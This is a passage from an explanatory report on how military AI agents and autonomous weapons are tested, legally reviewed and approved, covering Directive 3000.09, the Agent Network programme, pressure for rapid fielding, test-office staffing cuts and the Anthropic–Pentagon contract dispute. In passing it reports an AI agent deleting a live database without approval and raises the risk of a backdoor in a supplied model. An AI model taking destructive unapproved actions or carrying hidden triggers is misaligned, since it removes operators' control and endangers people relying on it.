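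Testers can then plant an error. They might tell the supply agent that the bridge carries 60 tonnes when the engineers' report lists 30, and use the system's logs to trace the false figure. Ideally, one of the agents notices the conflict and asks an officer about it. In a bad result, the final plan gives 60 tonnes as fact, and the commander cannot see where the figure came from.

Testers could check how memory affects an agent by running it with and without a week of planning history. If it suggests a southern route only when it has no history, they can search its memory for the reason. It may have stored an early report that the southern road was mined. If that report is wrong, correcting it might not be enough, because the agent may also have stored its own summaries of the report or passed them to other agents.

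### Claims that testers might still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim about how a language model or AI agent will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature.

One possible claim is that an AI agent is fit for a limited role. The army might approve it to draft supply options for a brigade in one region, using listed databases, but not to propose targets. Makers of self-driving cars similarly limit their claims to certain roads, speeds and weather. Richard and colleagues caution that military conditions are harder to list in advance, partly because an enemy is trying to change them.

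Testers might also show that the agent reached its answer in an acceptable way. An agent that uses last week's data can still get the right fuel total by luck, and a test that scored only the total would pass it. Checking the recorded steps would expose the mistake, but people have to decide which steps are acceptable, and reviewing thousands of them is laborious.

A third claim is that software will block certain actions before the agent takes them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. A rule that blocks any deletion a person hasn't approved could prevent that, and testers can try to break the rule thousands of times. It is much harder to write a rule that blocks every plan the commander would consider foolish.

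Finally, testers can measure how much the agent's behaviour normally varies from run to run, then watch for larger changes once a headquarters is using it. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent, with its original memory, and giving it some of the same live inputs as the working agent. If the two start to behave differently, the working agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. But the frozen copy may be wrong, since the working agent has more recent information, so people would still have to decide which differences are faults.

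The study does not try to re-establish the claim that a person can supervise an agent, because that would require experiments with operators, which were outside its scope.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon's largest public commitment to agents in command depends heavily on that missing claim. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes it as a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The companies involved include Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System that American forces already use, and Lumbra, which supplies software for coordinating agents.

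The announcement says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but names no test methods, pass marks or independent tester. The Pentagon may have a test plan, since a press release would not normally contain one, but outsiders cannot yet tell what result would stop or delay the project.

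A commander who can reject a bad option still can't choose one that the agents never presented, so testers should measure omissions as well as errors. They could take a month of recorded intelligence, have experienced analysts mark the developments that a commander needed to know about, and count how many the agents found. A second group of analysts, working without the agents, would show whether people miss the same ones. To test the commander's control, testers could plant a wrong target among the options, much as they would plant false reports for the drone's analysts.

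Defense One also reports doubts about what agents can do. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, argued in July 2025 that some tasks need more computation than a language model can perform while writing its answer, so it will make mistakes on them. An agent can avoid part of this problem by using ordinary software for difficult calculations, such as planning a route for 200 lorries. Testers would then need to check that the agent used the software and copied the result correctly. Pashkov warns against underestimating agents, and says he has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries about a confident agent that nobody is supervising or recording.

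The Pentagon will have many more agents than those in Agent Network. An intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that the department's systems let people build their own agents. The official welcomed the opportunities this created but acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. An agent that a staff officer builds to sort reports may be shaping a target list within days, without any tester knowing about it.

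## Legal review and permission to field

Under American rules, an agent that sorts reports for a target list is not a weapon, however much it affects what the army attacks. The army's unarmed drone is not a weapon either. If the army adds a small warhead so that the drone can attack the armoured vehicles it finds, lawyers have to decide whether the army may use the armed drone. In the United States, senior officials may also have to approve it.

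### Can anyone use it lawfully?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to review its new weapons. Reviewers must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A weapon fails if a treaty bans it outright, as with chemical weapons, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. It also fails if its users cannot aim it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. Lawyers generally judge a weapon by its expected use, because almost any weapon could be used unlawfully.

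More than 170 states, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. Israel is not a party, and neither are two NATO members, the United States and Turkey. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy instead. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

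Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a review took place. For example, Russia began using the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Russia has a duty to review such a weapon, but outsiders cannot infer from that duty what its lawyers examined.

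### Effects that nobody can foresee

Some critics argue that certain learned weapons could never pass an honest review:

1. Reviewers may approve a weapon only if they can determine that its expected use would be lawful.
2. To do that, they must foresee its effects well enough to know that its users can direct it at military targets and limit the harm to civilians.
3. For some learned weapons nobody can foresee the effects that well, because tests cover only a few of the conditions of war and no theory fills the gaps.
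4. Reviewers therefore cannot approve those weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds a similar view. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The second premise does not require reviewers to foresee every attack. Gunners cannot predict exactly where a shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter, and reviewers could likewise accept a known rate of error from the drone. However, an enemy who has studied the drone may be able to raise that rate by finding a way to make it attack buses, while an enemy can do little to change how shells scatter.

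A better reply is to challenge the third premise. An army can limit where, when and against what it uses a weapon, and tight enough limits may make the weapon's effects foreseeable even if the model's behavior is not. Even if the drone met the army's limit of one false alarm per 1,000 other vehicles, it could wrongly attack about ten vehicles a week on the busy road. On a 20-minute flight over a valley that most residents had left, it might see five civilian vehicles. At that error rate, it would make a wrong attack on no more than about one flight in 200. Even if the true error rate were 20 times higher, it would do so on about one flight in ten.

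Some limits on the damage a drone can do would hold even if its model failed completely. A drone with one warhead can make only one attack, and engineers can calculate the size of the blast. If a separate, checked monitor keeps the drone inside the valley, reviewers can describe the worst outcome without knowing how the model recognises a tank.

This reply depends on the limits holding in practice. Refugees may enter the valley after the planners have counted the traffic. The monitor may rely on satellite navigation that the enemy can spoof. Commanders may also want a larger area and a longer flight, because a weapon confined to empty valleys has little military use. The critics' argument is therefore strong against a drone that searches for targets over towns for days, and much weaker against one that searches briefly in a place people have just checked. Reviewers can account for this difference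 by approving a weapon only for stated uses.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review to the legal review and ordinary testing for some weapons. Whether a weapon needs it depends mainly on what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains the directive's categories, which would apply to the armed drone like this:

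| Category | How the drone would work | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An analyst selects a tank, and the drone steers itself into it | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The drone selects a tank and attacks unless the analyst stops it | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | The drone searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes |

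The defensive exemption covers supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These weapons may target only equipment, not people. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft on operations are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The exemption makes sense for defences against incoming missiles, since a crew that stopped to approve each shot might die. Automatic modes of air-defence systems such as Patriot probably qualify. But defensive weapons can also endanger friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed, and exempt weapons are checked only by the ordinary tests and legal review.

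The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it also does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Researchers can therefore experiment with an autonomous weapon before anyone asks for a senior review.

The line between the first two rows of the table is not always clear. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single target. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

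Policy can also determine a weapon's category. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. Reviewers need to know whether that step is built into the design or is a setting somebody could change. If a weapon is exempt from senior approval, the Department of Defense requires commanders to get that approval before using or modifying the weapon in ways the exemption doesn't cover.

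### Three signatures, twice

Three officials must approve the armed drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must also approve it before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes the operational test office, the chief AI office and the department's lawyers advises these officials.

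The early approval is useful because officials can still change the design cheaply. They might require a monitor, or a log of each detection, before the contractor has built anything. By the second approval, officials should have test results.

Those tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. It must be robust enough to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures. The time and area requirement puts the bounded-use reply into practice, because a drone that leaves the valley is supposed to stop searching for targets.

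The standard sets no error rate or number of trials. A single number for every weapon would be hard to defend, since a wrong attack on an empty boat matters less than one on a bus. But officials could accept 300 error-free trials for one drone and demand 3,000 for another without explaining the difference. The directive makes the research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. With an assurance case, the programme would have to justify the error rate it claims.

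Testers must also evaluate changes made after the first operational tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, these include changes that result from machine learning, so retraining the drone's model would require new tests. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. Modifying the drone to attack supply lorries in a city would require a new review, but retraining it to recognise muddier tanks probably would not.

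"Substantially" is a matter of judgement, and programme staff in a hurry have a reason to call each change minor. Twenty small updates could also produce a drone that behaves very differently from the approved one. Officials could approve a range of updates in advance and compare every new version with both its predecessor and the version they originally approved.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's requirements for testing and legal review are separate from the senior review.

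### Must a person approve each strike?

Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. Pentagon officials sometimes encourage this belief. In June 2026 one told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the directive as keeping an operator in the loop for autonomous capabilities.

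The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

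So a commander could send the armed drone over the valley for 20 minutes with orders to attack tanks, and nobody would have to approve each tank. The commander would have exercised judgement by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. If the drone had passed its senior review, the mission could comply with the directive, which does not ban any particular weapon.

The official's statement may still describe what American forces do now. Just Security found no reports that they had deployed an offensive weapon that works without human intervention, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that they had not. If so, the practice protects people only while commanders follow it, and they could stop without any change to the directive.

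### Reviews and waivers on record

There is almost no public record of how the senior review works in practice. Lawfare recounts that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through it. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

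The silence since then is hard to interpret. The services may have kept their weapons semi-autonomous or within the exemptions, which would mean the rule discouraged riskier designs or applied to few weapons. Officials may also have approved or rejected weapons in secret. Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the process is without at least a count of reviews and their outcomes.

Under the annual defence acts, the Secretary must report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires notice to the defence committees of any waiver. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the notice must arrive within 30 days and give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. The notice may include a classified annex. As of early December 2026, no waiver appears to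 have been made public, though one could have been issued in secret.

A notice after 30 days also gives Congress no chance to object beforehand. In a short war, a unit could receive a weapon under a waiver and use up its stock before the committees heard about it.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, a period of 90 days, and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. No updated version appears to be public as of early December.

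The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. The January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read, so they cannot tell what, if anything, has changed. The defence committees should learn of any change sooner, because the law requires the Secretary to notify them within 30 days and explain it.

The memorandum describes what the president wants only in general terms. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might mean requiring fewer signatures, and ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If the new directive used that definition, testers would have to try the drone in snow and over cities, even though its operating envelope excludes both. It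 would be sensible to check at least that the drone stops attacking in those conditions.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the rewrite in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he feared weaker reviews would lead to deaths among American troops, allies and civilians. He also said an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting something in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

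Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and later co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys, and that the current version was written to adapt to new technology. But he wants Congress to put into law the central role of human decisions about force.

Others are more concerned about what the directive leaves out. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software commanding a group of drones can be the real autonomous weapon. If that software assigns each drone a target, the drones only go where they are sent, and a review of the drone alone would miss the part that chooses whom to attack. CSIS would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

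This would close a gap, but the paper also proposes covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That much larger group would include the unarmed drone and perhaps an agent that plans ammunition deliveries, and three senior officials could not examine every such program carefully. A workable rule might require senior review when software passes targets to weapons and nobody has the time and information to check those targets.

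In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require weapons to let operators supervise them and intervene, and to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A strict reading of the supervision requirement could rule out a drone designed to keep hunting for targets after the enemy jams its link to the operator, which the 2023 directive permits with senior approval. Recording a learned model's logic would also be difficult. The House and Senate versions of the whole bill still differed in early December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

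### Britain and NATO

British lawyers would review the armed drone under Article 36, and the Ministry of Defence would also apply JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI. The November 2024 version calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website. A related British policy promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". This leaves the amount of control to be decided case by case, as does the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", although "meaningful human control" sounds stricter.

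The larger difference is in what the rules cover. JSP 936 covers AI across British defence, including software that only gives advice, so it would apply to both the unarmed drone and the headquarters agent. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer to answer for its responsible use of AI. The Pentagon also has ethical principles for all its AI, but it requires the three signatures only for a small class of weapons. The British system is more likely to catch dangerous targeting software, though the American one makes specific senior officials answerable for a specific weapon.

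British defence projects normally have to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, as evidence. American officials can ask for one too, but Directive 3000.09 states its requirements in terms of testing, verification and validation. Neither country sets an error rate that every weapon must meet.

Each NATO member approves its own weapons. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They also call for testing within well-defined uses, through NATO or national certification. Because each ally decides what evidence is enough, Britain could reject a drone that the United States had approved, and the two forces might still have to fight in the same area. Allies can at least share test data and the limits they have placed on a weapon.

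### The agreement in Geneva

States have discussed common rules at the United Nations for more than a decade, and in 2023 the United Nations set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. About 30 countries have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before they are more widely used, but the Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the United States did not support one. The United States argues in part that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

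Governments only agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2026, when a UN arms conference in Geneva gave experts two years for the task, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so either country could block a text it disliked.

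## The argument over speed and independent testing

The experts in Geneva have two years to draft their rules, while the Pentagon wants to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Its AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, sets this target and makes it a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, testing, contracting and hiring. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying of barriers in these areas, "we are blowing up these barriers." For testing, this could mean removing obstacles that slow testers, such as poor access to data, or dropping tests that slow developers. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can do either, because it may waive any requirement not set by statute.

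The board cannot waive the operational test office's duties on major weapons, because Congress wrote those duties into law. But many of the rules specific to AI are in the department's own documents, the AI test manual and Directive 3000.09. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, added to the pressure for speed.

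### The case for fielding sooner

The reasoning behind these orders runs roughly as follows:

1. Rivals are adopting military AI quickly, and a force that adopts it slowly will fall behind.
2. While a useful system waits for tests, troops who lack it die or fail in ways it would have prevented.
3. Units learn more from using a system than testers learn from testing it.
4. Developers can fix faults in software quickly once users report them.
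5. Armed forces should therefore field AI early and correct it in use.

Hegseth's strategy concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour follows what people intend. The strategy does not estimate either risk, so its argument depends on how well each premise holds for a particular system.

### China's own doubts

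Rivals are fielding AI, including Russia, with its V2U drone. But Hegseth's strategy describes a race for dominance, and China is the rival with the money and industry to win one.

Chinese military writing gives a mixed picture of how fast China is moving. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Many of the Chinese defence experts who wrote them thought their forces faced serious technical obstacles, including problems with data, networks and testing. Some also worried about whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. Hegseth's strategy fits the point about data, since it lists two decades of combat data as an American advantage that no other military can replicate.

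These doubts weaken the claim that any American delay gives China a lead. Fielding an unreliable weapon first is not necessarily an advantage. If Chinese officers also struggle to test their systems, the side that learns to test well may be able to rely on its AI sooner.

The Chinese articles are too old to cover the models of 2026, and researchers who want money for their field have a reason to stress its problems. An army can also field a system that its own experts doubt. If China were willing to lose more drones and kill more bystanders while it learned, it might overtake a more careful opponent. The articles therefore do not show that the United States has time to spare, but they do show that a general appeal to Chinese speed is not enough to justify skipping a particular test. Officials would need to know what China has fielded and how well it works.

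### What three months of testing costs

The claim that delay leads to deaths is the strongest part of the case for speed, because it is sometimes clearly true. Suppose an army loses 20 soldiers a month to small attack drones, and a new automatic gun would halve those losses. If the army spent three months testing the gun before using it, 30 soldiers would die whom the gun would have saved.

Testing can also save lives. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the tests reveal a serious fault that would otherwise have killed L people before anyone corrected it. The expected saving is 0.2 × L, so the tests save more lives than they cost only if:

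0.2 × L > 30, or L > 150

A fault in a short-range gun might well kill fewer than 150 people, so on these numbers the army should send the gun to the front at once.

But the calculation holds only if the gun works, which the army has not yet established. If there is an even chance that it doesn't reduce losses at all, a three-month delay would lead to 15 deaths on average, and the tests are worth doing if the fault would kill more than 75. Fielding the gun could even raise losses if it doesn't work and soldiers take fewer precautions because they rely on it.

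The result also depends on whether there is a war. If an army is losing nobody to drones, delaying the gun for three months of testing leads to almost no deaths. Supporters of speed can answer that a war might start at any time. If the chance is 1 per cent each month, there is about a 3 per cent chance that a war begins during the tests. If one did, the army could stop the tests and issue the gun, provided it had kept building guns during testing.

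In his strategy, Hegseth tells officials to approach these trade-offs "as if we were at war". That was accurate for a system that American forces needed in the campaign against Iran, but applying it to software that drafts plans at a headquarters not facing an enemy means counting losses that are not happening.

As a compromise between full testing and none, the army could also spend two weeks checking whether the gun fires on its own side, issue it to the units suffering the worst losses, and continue the other tests while those units use it.

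### Acquisition risk and operational risk

According to Military Times, Hegseth told an audience in November 2025 that the Pentagon would deliberately accept more acquisition risk so that its forces faced less operational risk. Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money, runs late or buys the wrong thing, and operational risk is the chance that forces fail in battle.

It is often sensible to risk wasting money to reduce delay. For example, the Pentagon might pay two companies to start building a drone before either design is proven. It would probably waste money on the design it rejected, but troops would get the chosen drone sooner.

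If officials instead skip an operational test that would have revealed a fault in the drone, troops take a faulty drone into battle. Officials have then increased the operational risk as well, unless the benefit of having the drone earlier outweighs the fault.

The Army took a great deal of acquisition risk with the Sergeant York gun, but it still ran operational tests, so no unit had to rely on the gun in combat. An official who wants to move fast can start production early, as the Army did, without waiting as long to test.

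### What users notice and what they miss

Under the 2026 strategy, the Pentagon will measure success through "continuous field experimentation", which means giving AI to operators, collecting their reactions within days and sending out updates. This has an advantage over testing because operators encounter conditions that testers did not think to try. A brigade flying the army's drone would probably discover within a week that smoke from burning fields causes false alarms, even if no test had included smoke.

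However, users see only some of a system's errors. The drone's analysts check only its alarms, so they find the false ones but not the tanks it misses. If the enemy started using a new camouflage net and the drone's recall fell from 95 to 50 per cent, the analysts would receive about half as many correct alarms, and the brigade might conclude that half the tanks had left.

The brigade could save its field video and have people check a random sample, but they would be doing a tester's job, and it takes a lot of work when tanks are scarce. On the road where one vehicle in 100 is armoured, reviewers would have to look at about 5,900 vehicles to find 59 armoured ones, which would take 98 hours at a minute per vehicle.

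Hegseth's strategy calls for the Pentagon to measure how much people use each AI system and how much it affects the mission, and to base funding mainly on the results. Usage is easy to record, but a high figure could reflect automation bias. Analysts who approve every alarm without checking use the drone heavily, while those who stop to examine the video may use it less. Effect on the mission is a better measure, but it is hard to separate from the effects of weather, luck and the enemy's mistakes.

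### How long a fault lasts

Supporters of early fielding are right that developers can now change software quickly. The X-62A team sometimes revised the fighter's flight software within a day. An army can also send a software correction to every drone it owns, but it cannot fix a badly designed gun barrel that way.

But repair accounts for only part of the time a fault remains in use, because somebody must first notice it. Suppose an army makes 100 flights a day with armed drones, and a fault causes a wrong attack on one flight in 500, or one every five days. If it takes 30 days to recognise the pattern and ten days to correct it, the fault causes about eight wrong attacks. Cutting the repair from ten days to one reduces that to about six. Noticing the fault a fortnight earlier would prevent more wrong attacks than the faster repair, reducing the total to about five.

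Retraining a system to fix a fault may introduce new ones, so testers have to repeat some of their work. The change can be especially large with a general-purpose language model, because the supplier often replaces the entire model. The 30-day target assumes regular replacements.

Thirty days can be enough for useful testing. Suppose testers want to show that no more than one in 100 of a model's supply plans is seriously wrong. By the 3/n rule, they need about 300 plans without such a fault. If an experienced officer takes four hours to check a plan, 30 officers could check all 300 in a 40-hour week. But the army would need to have the test problems, secure computers and officers ready before the company released the model. A shorter deadline requires more testing capacity, and a permanent team could meet it more easily than one assembled for each release.

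Testing does not seem to be the only reason the department has had trouble meeting its own timetable. Grok and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, almost eight months after Hegseth set the 30-day target, and Vincent called their arrival "long-anticipated". The delay does not prove that the department missed the target, since the companies may have supplied newer versions than the ones it first discussed.

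### Cuts at the operational test office

In May 2025, before issuing the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink and to drop work that the law did not require. Military Times reports that he cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. By that September, the office had 45 positions.

Hegseth wrote in his memo that he wanted to eliminate functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, that he expected to save $300 million a year, and that the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. Service testers had made a similar complaint about redundancy in the 1990s, when they told GAO that the office's extra tests were often unnecessary. GAO found that the 2025 changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

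The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts explain at most part of the fall, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. GAO did not establish how many programmes the office would have kept on the list if its staff had not been cut.

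Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian position before the cuts and almost four afterwards. The comparison is crude because the positions include administrators and exclude military staff. But it fits the accounts of the office's action officers, who assess individual weapons. They told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

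Some of the losses affect AI in particular. The office closed the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Action officers described gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which testers need to jam a drone realistically. The office also lost access to some test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and staff had less of the secure space they need to handle classified results. It did add units for cyber and space, and staffed them faster than most others.

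Many fast programmes fall outside the office's oversight. To field prototypes and proven technology quickly, the Pentagon buys some systems through the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips several of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes.

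GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had called the cuts "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced them. GAO's evidence, however, rests heavily on interviews with staff who had lost colleagues to the cuts, and GAO does not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would previously have caught. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, because the fault might not have been recorded.

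GAO raised questions for Congress but made no formal recommendations. Legislators could, for instance, require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes, or help the Pentagon build its own store of test data instead of depending on a contractor's. Congress had also asked the office for its own account of how the cuts affected testing, due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law. The office had not delivered it by May and was still analysing its staff and workload as of June.

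### Three people in ten posts

The Pentagon's effort to make AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful, which it calls responsible AI, has similar staffing problems. The chief AI office leads the effort, and the services and agencies carry it out. By February 2026, the office overseeing it had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

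GAO reported in October that the chief AI office also had trouble getting different parts of the Pentagon to work together. The office has a forum where they are supposed to discuss and resolve problems with responsible AI. GAO recommended that the office define who does what in the forum and how often it meets, which suggests that neither was settled. GAO also recommended that the office address its staff shortage.

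The department originally justified this work as a way to speed adoption. According to its 2022 plan, people hesitate to use AI they are unsure about, and responsible AI overcomes that hesitation. Officials told GAO that the responsible AI division was supposed to speed adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy obstacles. On this view, the division's seven empty posts slow adoption.

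That may be too convenient, because some tests will find that a system should not be fielded, and testing then slows adoption. But the department's original view has some support. The West Point cadets followed well-tested advisers more readily, and the war college officers preferred regulated systems. Troops who receive an untested model in 30 days may take much longer to start relying on it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

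Along with the strategy's demand for speed, Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid particular military uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The second ban led to an unusual public dispute over who should judge whether a model is fit for use in a weapon.

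The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the chief AI office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Both restrictions already applied. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use, and the company agreed to drop most of them.

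Anthropic based its case on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not carry out autonomous killing reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered to help it move to another supplier if it preferred one.

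Hegseth told Anthropic in a meeting on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would hardly have time for such a call. Michael also worried that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, although Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

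The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the most persuasive version of the Pentagon's argument that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on an important technology creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

### Who had tested what

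Neither side based its argument on Claude's error rate in a particular weapon. Anthropic's ban covered every lethal autonomous use. It would have applied equally to a system that searched for people in a town and to one that attacked only tanks in an empty valley for 20 minutes, although the evidence needed for each is very different. The Pentagon's clause is no better as a test of fitness, because the model could perform badly at a use that is lawful in principle. The department would have to establish reliability separately, through its own tests and reviews.

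Under an existing process, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test a new Claude model's security and evaluate its behaviour on prompts that imitate real tasks before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or change the model, and engineers must train a new model to replace it. The California court noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its file why tests before deployment would miss the hidden biases and gradual decline that Michael feared.

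These facts weaken Michael's warning about sabotage during an operation, but they do not resolve his concern about the next version, which Anthropic would train and the Pentagon would have to accept or reject. Tests might also miss a deliberate backdoor, as they might in the army's drone. But the department conceded in court that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot inspect.

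Anthropic's warning that Claude was not ready deserves weight because developers usually have a financial interest in calling a model ready, and the company was risking a large contract by saying otherwise. But Anthropic also had a public position on AI safety to defend, and it did not know which missions, sensors and safeguards the military might combine with the model. In an assurance case, its warning would be a defeater, which the weapon's testers would have to answer with evidence. An official responsible for the weapon would then decide. Neither the contract terms Anthropic wanted nor those Hegseth wanted required this process.

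### The sanctions and the two rulings

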